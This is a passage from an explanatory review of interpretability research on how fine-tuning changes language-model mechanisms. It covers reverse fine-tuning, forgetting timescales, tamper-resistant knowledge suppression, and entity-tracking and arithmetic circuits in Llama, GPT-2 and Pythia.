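A modest number of counterexamples changed this. At the same rate, accuracy on uncorrelated strings was 97.0% when 80% of the training strings had the correlation, but 39.3% when 90% did. At a rate of 10⁻¹, the model counted b's perfectly in most conditions, but the original counting mechanism became distorted. Jain and colleagues describe this as learning the new task through a different capability.

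The compiled model could not count b's before fine-tuning, so this result is the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning built a new circuit. But the attention maps can't show how much of the circuit was new. Fine-tuning may have changed only the test for the letter and kept the later steps, which turn selected positions into a number. Finding out would require patching between the compiled and fine-tuned models, step by step.

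Another compiled program, which is easier to divide into parts, finds the fifth-largest letter in a string. Its first block sorts the letters, and its last block reads off the one in the required place. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to return a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the sorting step stayed intact, the reading step changed, and accuracy reached 91.1%. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻², fine-tuning damaged the sorting step without replacing it, and accuracy was only 28.5% and 52.6%. At 10⁻¹, fine-tuning also damaged the sorting step, but the model found another solution and reached 99.3%.

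### From counting letters to language models

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Their experiments support the narrower claim that fine-tuning at a low learning rate tends to find a small change to an existing ability when such a change fits the training data. When the researchers removed the correlation and raised the learning rate, the models often learned the new count. The experiments can't show how often fine-tuning only adjusts an existing ability in practice, because the researchers chose the correlation, its strength and the learning rates, while real fine-tuning data may contain many such correlations or almost none.

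A weakness of the compiled models, noted in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), is that their weights are very different from those that training produces. Tracr gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, while trained networks often store many features in overlapping directions. Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise to the compiled weights and avoid adaptive optimisers, because the weights were so sparse that training became unstable. Lindner and colleagues themselves advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method, not as full validation.

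They also found that training can change a compiled mechanism with almost no change in its answers. They compressed a compiled sorting program by training a single matrix that squeezed its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 is identical. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a letter, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. This was compression, not fine-tuning, but it shows that even tightly restricted training can change how a model represents something.

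The grammar models are more realistic because they learned their abilities, but they worked with only three letters and five kinds of task. A large language model has many abilities that could partly solve a new task, and different abilities may share neurons. Removing 15 neurons might therefore damage several abilities at once.

Some evidence suggests that findings from such small models carry over to larger ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) studied safety training in small models on synthetic data and compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. In both settings, safety training made the internal activations for safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters, but this doesn't show that the change is confined to a few neurons. Jain and colleagues ran their own check on a 91-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, but they used probes and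 retraining, which can't show that a change is localized.

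## What fast recovery of a suppressed ability shows

Researchers can search a fine-tuned model for an old ability by probing or pruning it. In reverse fine-tuning, they train the model again and measure how quickly the ability returns. If this takes far less training than a model without the ability needs to learn it, fine-tuning probably didn't erase the ability, since the new training would otherwise have had to rebuild it.

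Fast recovery is evidence that an ability survived fine-tuning only if a model that never had the ability learns it more slowly. Suppose a shop retrains its courteous assistant on 50 abusive letters, and the assistant starts insulting customers. The assistant may have kept the ability to insult, or 50 letters may be enough to teach it to any model that writes decent English. To find out, the shop needs a control model that was never trained on abusive letters. If the control also needs about 50 letters, the assistant's fast recovery is no evidence that the ability survived. If the control needs 5,000, the assistant probably kept at least part of the ability.

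A network with random weights is a poor control for testing whether a suppressed ability survived fine-tuning. It hasn't even learned grammar, so almost any pretrained model will learn the ability faster, including one that never had it. The control should be a model pretrained the same way but without gaining that ability. For a large language model, that means repeating the pretraining on filtered data, so most of the careful evidence comes from small models.

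### Reverse fine-tuning in the counting models

Jain and colleagues took the models they had fine-tuned to count b's and trained them again to count a's. Their control was a model that had only learned to count b's, which they then trained to count a's for the first time. They tested all the models on strings without the planted correlation.

Recovery speed depended on the base model. If it could already count b's well, fine-tuned models regained the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps, even when they had stopped counting a's correctly. If it had rarely been trained to count b's, recovery took about 3,000 steps. The control took 4,500 steps and reached perfect accuracy at the medium learning rate but not the small one.

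A saving of a third is small, and it doesn't suggest that the ability was intact beneath a wrapper. Probing had also shown the greatest loss in the count of a's in these models, so partial damage is a plausible explanation. But the control could already count b's, and it probably needed only to apply the same counting steps to a different letter. Some of the old ability could therefore have survived and still given these models only a modest advantage over the control.

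### Twists in children's stories

Jain and colleagues ran the same test on their model of children's stories. Pretraining had taught it to write stories with requested features, such as a twist, foreshadowing or a bad ending. They then fine-tuned it to stop writing twists, using filtered data, either alone or with one of two alterations called randomisation and mix & match. Finally, they retrained it to write twists and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model to judge which stories had one. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining.

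This is the share of stories with a twist at each step of retraining, for the models fine-tuned at the medium learning rate:

| Model | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix & match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control without twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

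Two of the fine-tuned models still wrote many twists at step 0, so fine-tuning had only partly suppressed the ability they "recovered". At the other learning rate, the three models started at 69%, 12% and 50%. The fairest comparison in the table is between the randomisation model and the control, which both started at 12%. After 30 steps the randomisation model was 25 points ahead, but by step 3,000 the control had overtaken it.

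The samples also seem to have been very small. All but one of the percentages that Jain and colleagues report match a whole number of sixteenths, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The 25-point lead would then be a difference of four stories, and the odd fall from 88% to 50% in the mix & match row could be due to chance. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

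### Fast suppression and slow drift

The counting and story experiments each examine a model after a single period of fine-tuning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* instead follows a model for up to 10 million fine-tuning steps. It uses an artificial language in which each sequence of 16 tokens grows from one symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and so on for four levels. The main experiment has 24 symbols, and at each level six different pairs can stand for the same symbol, like synonyms. No pair stands for more than one symbol, so every sequence has exactly one derivation. The model saw 128 million of the language's roughly 11 trillion possible sequences in pretraining, so it couldn't have memorised them all.

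For fine-tuning, the researchers kept three of the six pairs for each symbol and deleted the others. The deleted pairs stopped appearing in the training data, but nothing in the training penalised them. The model had no new rules to learn, unlike in the experiment where the researchers drew new rules for one level of the grammar.

A model can stop writing a pair and still understand it. Suppose "k m" and "r t" both stand for the symbol P, and fine-tuning deletes "r t". A model that still understands "r t" will read it in a prompt as P and continue exactly as it would after "k m". The researchers measured writing as the share of deleted rules in sequences the model generated. To measure understanding, they swapped a kept pair for a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal vectors before and after the swap to see how similar they were.

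The share of deleted rules in the sequences the model generated fell from half to almost zero, starting with the lowest level of the grammar. The internal vectors barely changed during this period, and the model still made good predictions after reading deleted pairs. The vectors and these predictions deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate, η. The optimiser in these experiments, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight the same way, the steps add up. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel. After t steps the weight has moved about

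ηt under a steady push

η√t under random pushes

The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and to 1/η² for random ones. Across the three learning rates the researchers tried, the number of steps needed to suppress the deleted rules scaled as 1/η, and the number needed to lose the representations scaled as 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth thus makes suppression take ten times as many steps and the loss of representations a hundred times as many. This leaves a long period in which the model has the ability but doesn't use it, which may be why Jain and colleagues found wrappers most consistently at their smallest learning rate.

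Two further tests support the claim that random drift destroys the representations. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering a token's score once it was far enough below the top score. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. In the other, they added a pull towards the pretrained weights. When this pull was strong enough, the representations survived the whole run, but the deleted rules still disappeared from the model's output just as quickly.

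Higher levels of the grammar took longer to suppress, by a factor of about √3 per level when three pairs per symbol remained. Pretraining had slowed far more, by about a factor of six for each level above the second. The researchers think this is because fine-tuning can reuse the hierarchy that pretraining had to build. Their model of the suppression times, which only reweights fixed features, holds only at the lowest level. At higher levels, a linear approximation of the network around its pretrained weights suppressed more slowly than the real network. So some features changed early on, even though the deleted pairs kept their old representations.

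### Relearning deleted rules and a lost language

The researchers also trained the fine-tuned models on the full grammar again, starting from checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in use at a level. The share in the full grammar is 50%. For comparison, they trained a network from random weights.

When recovery started after suppression but before the representations had decayed, levels two to four came back faster than the random network learned them, and the advantage was larger at higher levels. From the latest checkpoint, only the top level came back faster. From every checkpoint, the lowest level came back more slowly than the random network learned it. The random network learns that level within very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression. This experiment used a single training run.

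Relearning also began to slow before a probe detected any loss of the representations. Further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to reverse that too. Relearning time therefore depends on both how much of the ability is left and how strongly fine-tuning has suppressed it.

The random network is a weak control here because the fine-tuned model could still apply the kept rules at every level. Comparing the fine-tuned model with a network trained only on those rules would have shown how much of its advantage came from them.

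The researchers included that type of control when they repeated the study with natural language. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. After about step 100, its internal vectors for coherent French sentences began to resemble those for the same sentences with the words shuffled, a sign that it was losing its knowledge of French.

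They then trained it on both languages again and compared it with the original bilingual model, a model pretrained only on English, and a network with random weights. From the checkpoint at step 100, French returned almost immediately to the bilingual model's level. From checkpoints at step 1,000 and later, recovering French took nearly as long as the English-only model took to learn it. The English-only model learned French faster than the random network because some of what it knew about English carried over. If the random network had been the only control, the later checkpoints could have appeared to retain French that they had largely lost.

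The "slow" stage also began early in this experiment. A hundred steps was 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining run, and many ordinary fine-tuning runs are longer. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they removed English instead of French, and when they paired English with Turkish, but they did only one fine-tuning run in each case. They also trained certain formatting habits out of two larger code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found the two timescales only in some cases.

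### A corrupted circuit that training restored

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, examined both whether the behaviour recovers and which components recover. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to". The correct next word is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced the model's ability to complete such sentences to a circuit in which some heads, called name movers, copy a name to the output, and others steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

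Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended with a random name instead of the right one. After three epochs (passes through the data), the model's top answer for an example sentence was still the right name, Mary, with a logit of 21.70, but Elizabeth, a name that isn't in the sentence, had 21.40. The name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name. With longer training, the model stopped preferring the right name. They traced the damage to heads in the original circuit and found no new mechanism that suppressed the answer. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned after very few epochs.

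The return of the same mechanisms is better evidence of reuse than the speed of recovery, because these heads respond quickly to this data even in the uncorrupted model. There, one epoch on correct sentences raised the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names from about 3.5 to 6.3, and three epochs raised it to 11.6. Over those three epochs, a head that had served mainly as a backup also began to work as a name mover. Retraining can therefore lead new heads to perform an existing function, so a restored circuit may differ from the original. A control is also hard to find, because it would have to be a GPT-2 that learned English without learning to keep track of names.

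### When a slow or failed recovery misleads

Even if quick recovery is evidence that an ability survived, slow or failed recovery may not be evidence that it didn't. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) tested a related inference in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along one line, so removing B's direction would also remove A's. Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop reconstructing B, then tried to bring B back without retraining by restoring a single number, the bias of B's output.

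The repair worked fairly well when they kept the compression stage fixed. The AUC for telling inputs with B from inputs without it rose from 0.505, which is close to guessing, to 0.815, compared with 0.853 before suppression in a similar group of networks. When the compression stage could train as fast as the rest, the same repair reached only 0.501, and a linear probe found almost nothing either (0.511). A more flexible probe still detected B, scoring 0.722, so the signal remained but was too weak for the repair or the linear probe to pick up. It was also fragile, since a little added noise reduced the flexible probe's score to 0.502.

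The signal also weakened for a different reason than in the grammar experiment. Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's, and B's contribution to the compressed numbers still shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the inputs, its contribution didn't shrink. B had been interfering with the other features, so reducing its contribution improved the trained outputs. Forgetting through random drift may therefore be a special case, and abilities that share space with others may decay faster.

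One failed repair also shows that higher output alone doesn't establish recovery. When Samanta and colleagues changed the network to report the absolute value of its hidden score for B, the output rose, but it rose more for inputs that contained only A. Likewise, a model that writes more twists hasn't fully recovered the ability unless it can also leave them out when nobody asks for one.

In language models, work on tamper resistance provides the clearest evidence against using relearning time to measure how much of an ability is left. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop other people from fine-tuning it, and fine-tuning can often quickly reverse training that removed unwanted knowledge after pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for unwanted knowledge. They removed the most heavily medical documents from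 the pretraining data and, throughout pretraining, regularly took a small step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as a model pretrained on everything.

At about a billion parameters, the model pretrained on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens of relearning, and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the suppressed model needed only about three times as many. If relearning time measured how much knowledge was left, the suppressed model would have had less medical knowledge than the filtered one. Some medicine survives any filter, but that can't account for a twentyfold difference. Suppression seems to have made the knowledge harder to learn.

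Some of the extra training must go into reversing the suppression, as with the deleted grammar rules, but the initial damage poorly predicts how much. In a small-scale comparison, Glarou and Jaggi tested two ways of keeping the optimiser's running statistics. Suppression raised the loss on medical text by 0.47 with one and by 10.99 with the other. Yet both models needed about 1.6 times as much retraining as the filtered model, because nearly all of the additional loss vanished within the first few steps. They suggest comparing the models' internal representations to learn whether they differ in the medical knowledge that remains or in how it is organised.

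The absolute amounts are small. Even the 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every model eventually reached the target. Whatever the reason for the delay, relearning time is useful to a developer worried about tampering because it measures how much training someone would need to restore the ability.

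## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can improve its performance on another. Meta's Llama-7B correctly answers 66% of a set of simple questions about which object is in which box. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic answer 82% correctly. Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit the base model uses to answer these questions, then looked for it in the fine-tuned versions.

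Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them: "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ... Box F contains the". The next word should be "apple". The letters are random, and guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy. Prakash and colleagues adapted the task from a dataset by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, which names the box before the object. They reversed that order in the list because a model could otherwise find "Box F contains the" earlier in the text and copy the next word. They also left out the dataset's harder questions, in which objects move between boxes.

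Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that chatbot users had shared online, and Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems using LoRA. They trained the third, FLoat-7B, themselves on the same arithmetic data, using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

### From 1,024 heads to a circuit of 72

Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads. Prakash and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node, and they found the important ones by path patching. They paired 300 prompts with noise prompts that had other letters, objects and questions. For each path they replaced the activations with those from the noise prompt and computed

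score = (p_patch − p_orig) / p_orig

where p_orig is the probability of the right answer before the replacement and p_patch is the probability after it. A path whose replacement cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 scores −0.75.

They worked backwards from the output. The heads with the most negative direct scores attend to the right object, "apple" in the example. They then searched for heads that affect those heads, and repeated the search twice more, which gave four groups:

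| Group | Heads | Position in the example | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | "F" in the list | Collect information about the entry |
| Position Detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | Find which entry the question refers to |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | The final "the" | Bring that position to the end of the prompt |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | The final "the" | Attend to "apple" and copy it to the output |

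An attention head's query determines where it attends, and the head copies a value from there. The Structure Readers change what the Position Detectors copy, and the Position Detectors change what the Position Transmitters copy. The Position Transmitters change the Value Fetchers' queries, so they control where those heads attend.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues kept 90, then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. These 72 heads alone scored 66%, the same as the whole model, while random sets of the same size scored about 0%.

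### How masking assigned the jobs

A head that attends to the right place could be carrying the object, the box's letter or the position of the entry. Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking to distinguish these. Each desideratum is a pair of prompts plus the answer the model should give if the patched heads carry a particular kind of information.

In their example, the original prompt puts the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X. The alternative prompt puts the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C. The researchers patch heads from the alternative run into the original run, and the question in the alternative prompt depends on the test:

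| Information tested | Question in the alternative prompt | Answer after patching if the heads carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | cup |
| Letter | Box Y | pot |
| Position | Box C | cross |

The cross is the answer to the position test because it is third in its list, like the computer.

Testing heads one at a time would miss those that only work together, so the method learns which heads to patch. Each head gets a mask value W, which is 1 if the head keeps its original output and 0 if the alternative replaces it. Gradient descent adjusts the values to minimise

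loss = −(logit of the target answer) + 0.01 × Σ(1 − W)

The first term rewards patches that produce the target answer, and the second penalises each patched head. Prakash and colleagues learned the masks on 1,000 examples and tested the selected heads on 500 others, repeating this ten times with different samples.

All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object. Five of the 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried the position. The Structure Readers responded to none of the tests, so their name describes only where they attend.

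Further tests on the Position Transmitters suggest that the "position" they transmit is an entry's place in the list, counted from the start. Adding irrelevant words at the start hardly mattered, and patching still produced the predicted object 35% of the time. The rate fell to 25% when another entry was added at the start, and to 18% when "is in" was replaced with "is not in". The highest rate in this series was 38%, so a pure position signal leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

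### Most of the accuracy, less than half of the gain

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same list of 72 nodes and ran it in each fine-tuned model with that model's own weights. These are the results on 500 prompts:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
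| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The Llama-7B circuit accounts for most of the entity-tracking performance in every model. Its high score in Vicuna is weak evidence about how fine-tuning improves a model, because Vicuna barely improved on Llama-7B at this task.

Goat is 16 points more accurate than Llama. The accuracy of Llama's circuit rose by 7 points, from 0.66 to 0.73, and the other 9 points depend on heads outside it. The circuit therefore captures 44% of the gain, although its faithfulness in Goat is 0.89. In FLoat, it captures 6 of the 16 points. These splits are rough because each accuracy was measured on 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points.

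Faithfulness looks so much higher because it counts accuracy that Llama already had. If the circuit's accuracy had stayed at 0.66 in Goat, it would have captured none of the improvement but would still have a faithfulness of 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. Its actual faithfulness in Goat, 0.89, is a bit less than halfway from 0.80 to 1.

Even these gains may not come entirely from better heads, because the circuit's score also depends on the MLP blocks. Training could change every weight in FLoat, so better MLP blocks could account for some of the circuit's improvement.

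### The larger circuits in Goat and FLoat

When Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole search in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads. These had the same four groups at the same token positions, and masking again linked the object to the Value Fetchers and the position to the two Position groups. The circuits scored 0.81 in Goat and 0.82 in FLoat, each recovering nearly all of its own model's accuracy.

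Prakash and colleagues call the larger circuits approximate supersets of the original. In both, 54 of Llama's 72 nodes (75%) recur in the same group. According to the published lists of heads, another five of Llama's Value Fetchers appear among Goat's Position Transmitters. These heads may have changed function, or the search may have grouped them differently.

The growth from 72 to 175 heads is partly due to the researchers keeping 90 candidates before pruning in Llama but 200 in Goat and FLoat. Searching Llama with the larger limit would have shown how many of the additional heads already helped in the base model.

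Prakash and colleagues ran Llama with its own weights but kept only the 175 heads in Goat's circuit, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, which is 11 of the 16 points that Goat gained, without any fine-tuning. They speculate that Llama contains heads that make the right answer less likely, and that Goat's circuit happens to exclude them.

If so, arithmetic training could have improved entity tracking partly by weakening this interference. The same test with FLoat's list raised Llama's accuracy to only 0.69, so the effect may depend on which heads the search selected. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning built the extra heads' functions from scratch.

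They also removed each group from the full models. Here each model loses the group found in its own circuit:

| Group removed | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Value Fetchers | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Position Transmitters | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Position Detectors | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Structure Readers | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

All three models need the position heads, which is good evidence that fine-tuning kept that step. However, FLoat still answers 51% of the questions correctly with all 68 of its Value Fetchers removed, while Llama falls to 19% with 40 removed. Other heads in FLoat must be able to fetch the object. They may be backup heads, or regular contributors that the search missed. The experiments also don't rule out that some of them belong to a second mechanism.

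### Patching from one model into another

Running the old circuit in a new model shows how much it achieves, but not which step improved. To find that out, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which they carried out in four steps:

1. Run Goat on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
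3. Let the rest of Llama compute the answer with its own weights.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and compare the accuracy with that of each unpatched model.

The method only works if both models represent information in compatible ways. Two networks trained separately would probably use different directions for the same information, and the patched vectors would be noise to the receiving model. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama could use activations from both Goat and FLoat, which is itself evidence that fine-tuning kept much of the old representation. (Later studies have used other ways of swapping parts between models, with pitfalls of their own.)

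Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the Position Transmitters also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models represent the correct object better and transmit better information about its position.

Patching Goat's Value Fetcher activations into Llama improves the answer but doesn't make clear where in the network Goat improved. These heads write the object to the output, so their activations already include the benefit of every earlier improvement. Patching the Position Transmitters is more informative, because Llama's own later heads still have to find the object, and they do it better with Goat's position signal.

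The researchers patched heads from the circuits found in Goat and FLoat, rather than the 72 heads in Llama's circuit. Of the 56 Value Fetchers they patched from Goat, at most 27 are also Value Fetchers in Llama's circuit. The experiment therefore can't show that the original heads improved enough to explain the gain. Patching only the heads that both circuits share would have tested this.

### The case for calling it the same mechanism

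Prakash and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the procedure more than the exact list of heads. In all four models, some heads find the position of the entry, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and others use it to fetch the object. The extra heads in Goat and FLoat do these same jobs, so they don't change the mechanism under this definition.

Masking gave no evidence that arithmetic training had led the model to match the box's letter instead of tracking the position, or had given the old heads new functions. The activations were also compatible between models. The opposite result on any of these points would have counted against this claim.

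A critic can reply that the procedure is so general that most working solutions would fit it, since any model has to identify the right entry and copy its object. At the level of heads, the circuit more than doubled in size, a quarter of the original nodes did not reappear in their old group, and the original list captured less than half of the gain. Prakash and colleagues wrote "primarily the same circuit" for the base and fine-tuned models in their paper's abstract, but only "the same circuit" in their conference abstract.

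Of the four possible outcomes, amplification fits best, because the old nodes improved and other heads that could already help came to matter more. Some recombination is also possible, since nobody compared the strength of individual connections before and after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, but they suggest that developing safe base models could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour. Improvement on a task about boxes, as a side effect of arithmetic training, is weak evidence for that.

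### Later work on binding

Researchers now study this ability as binding, which means linking an object to its box, or a person to a property, so the model can retrieve one from the other. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites Prakash and colleagues as finding that fine-tuning sharpens a positional mechanism. Other studies suggest that both the mechanism and the meaning of "positional" are more complicated.

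Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used much the same search on prompts in which two boxes swap their contents. They found a similar chain of head groups in instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads scored 0.89 on their own, against 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random heads. The model seemed to keep its original list of boxes after the swap and select which entry to read when the question arrived. This supports the general picture of heads that route a lookup to an entry, but Oh and Demberg used the earlier circuit as a guide when naming the groups and didn't compare base models with fine-tuned ones.

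Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) revise this account more substantially in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They tested nine instruction-tuned models and found three ways of retrieving a bound item. In the box example, a positional mechanism looks for the first entry, a lexical mechanism looks for the entry that contains "F", and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to "apple" itself. In lists of 20 entries, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one Gemma model's behaviour. A description of that model's predictions based only on position scored 0.44 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Assuming that every entry was equally likely scored 0.5, and a description combining all three mechanisms scored 0.95.

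The positional signal is more reliable in short lists, so it should be more reliable with seven boxes than with 20. Still, Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the earlier evidence for a positional mechanism with seven entries had low faithfulness, which fits the 38% ceiling in the position tests on Llama.

When the answer comes before the item in the question, as "apple" comes before "F", a transformer can't store "F" at the earlier word because attention only reaches backwards. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models then rely on the reflexive pointer. They also found that if researchers patch the pointer into a prompt that doesn't contain the object it points to, the pointer fails and the model falls back on position. Prakash and colleagues used different objects in their original and alternative prompts, so their masks would have missed a reflexive pointer. Arithmetic training could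 therefore have strengthened one without their tests detecting it.

The mixture also depends on how a model encodes the order of its tokens. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured it in 22 instruction-tuned models. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that, like Llama-7B, use rotary position encoding in every layer. In the other nine, which vary the encoding between layers, the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share. The positional mechanism is therefore plausibly the main one in Llama-7B, but a newer model could solve the same box task mainly with another.

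Jeon and Strube (2025), in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned models on the entity tasks themselves, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision. The tuned models classified much better and attended more to the tokens that name entities. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning amplified an existing mechanism, but attention patterns alone can't show whether the extra attention caused the improvement.

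## Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Llama-7B could already answer two thirds of the box questions, so arithmetic training had a working mechanism to improve. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that studying tasks the base model can already do favours the conclusion that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. GPT-2, for example, correctly completes about 98% of sentences like the one about John and Mary before any fine-tuning. The paper therefore uses arithmetic problems that the base model mostly gets wrong and answers much more accurately after fine-tuning.

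### Five mathematical tasks

Wang and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. They repeated the addition and subtraction experiment on two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The other tasks were multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence, finding a least common multiple, and evaluating a linear function. In one function problem, for example, the model is given y = 5x + 201 and the values of y for x = 1, 2 and 3, and must produce the fourth value. Each dataset had 2,000 to 5,000 problems. They used 80% for training and kept the rest for measuring accuracy and finding circuits.

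| Task | Base model | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.75% | 96.25% | 95.75% |
| Sequences | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

These gains are much larger than the 16 points in the box task. But a low score doesn't mean that the ability is missing. The base model gets 46.9% of the sums with the smallest numbers right, which is too many for guessing, and its accuracy falls steadily to 24.9%, 18.3%, 12.2% and 9.9% as the numbers grow. It may have a weak general method, or it may have memorised many small sums. Fine-tuning could build on either.

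### Comparing circuits during training

Patching every edge separately at every stage of training would be slow, so Wang and colleagues estimated each edge's importance with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The method works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean problem, such as 12 + 7, and on a corrupted one, such as 12 − 7, and record what each edge carries in both runs.
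2. Move from one set of activations to the other in five steps, and at each step compute the gradient of the loss with respect to what the edge carries.
3. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the average gradient.

As a formula, with e for the activation on an edge and L for the loss,

score = | (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/5) Σ ∇L |

The score approximates how much the loss would change if the corrupted activation replaced the clean one. Averaging over five points helps because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an edge that matters. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, both before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it.

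On most tasks the circuits had a faithfulness above 80% throughout. The main exception was addition and subtraction, where it was 77.52% before fine-tuning. In a base model that gets most sums wrong, a faithful circuit reproduces mostly wrong answers. The experiment therefore compares how the base model produces its answers with how the tuned model produces better ones.

To measure how much a circuit changed, they counted the nodes (or edges) that differed between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over all n transitions:

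change rate = (1/n) Σ (changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (size of the initial circuit) × 100%

On the three tasks that Wang and colleagues highlight (addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples), edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. For example, if a circuit starts with 200 nodes and 2,000 edges, and 10 nodes and 250 edges change between two checkpoints, the rates are 5% for nodes and 12.5% for edges. Both rates fell as accuracy rose. The edges added or removed were mostly in the middle layers, and the first layers hardly changed. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under two other methods that train few weights, and in the two larger models. OPT-6.7B, the largest, changed the most.

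Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by rewiring existing components, and they contrast this with earlier studies that found only small additions. The contrast is less direct than it seems because Prakash and colleagues compared lists of attention heads rather than edges.

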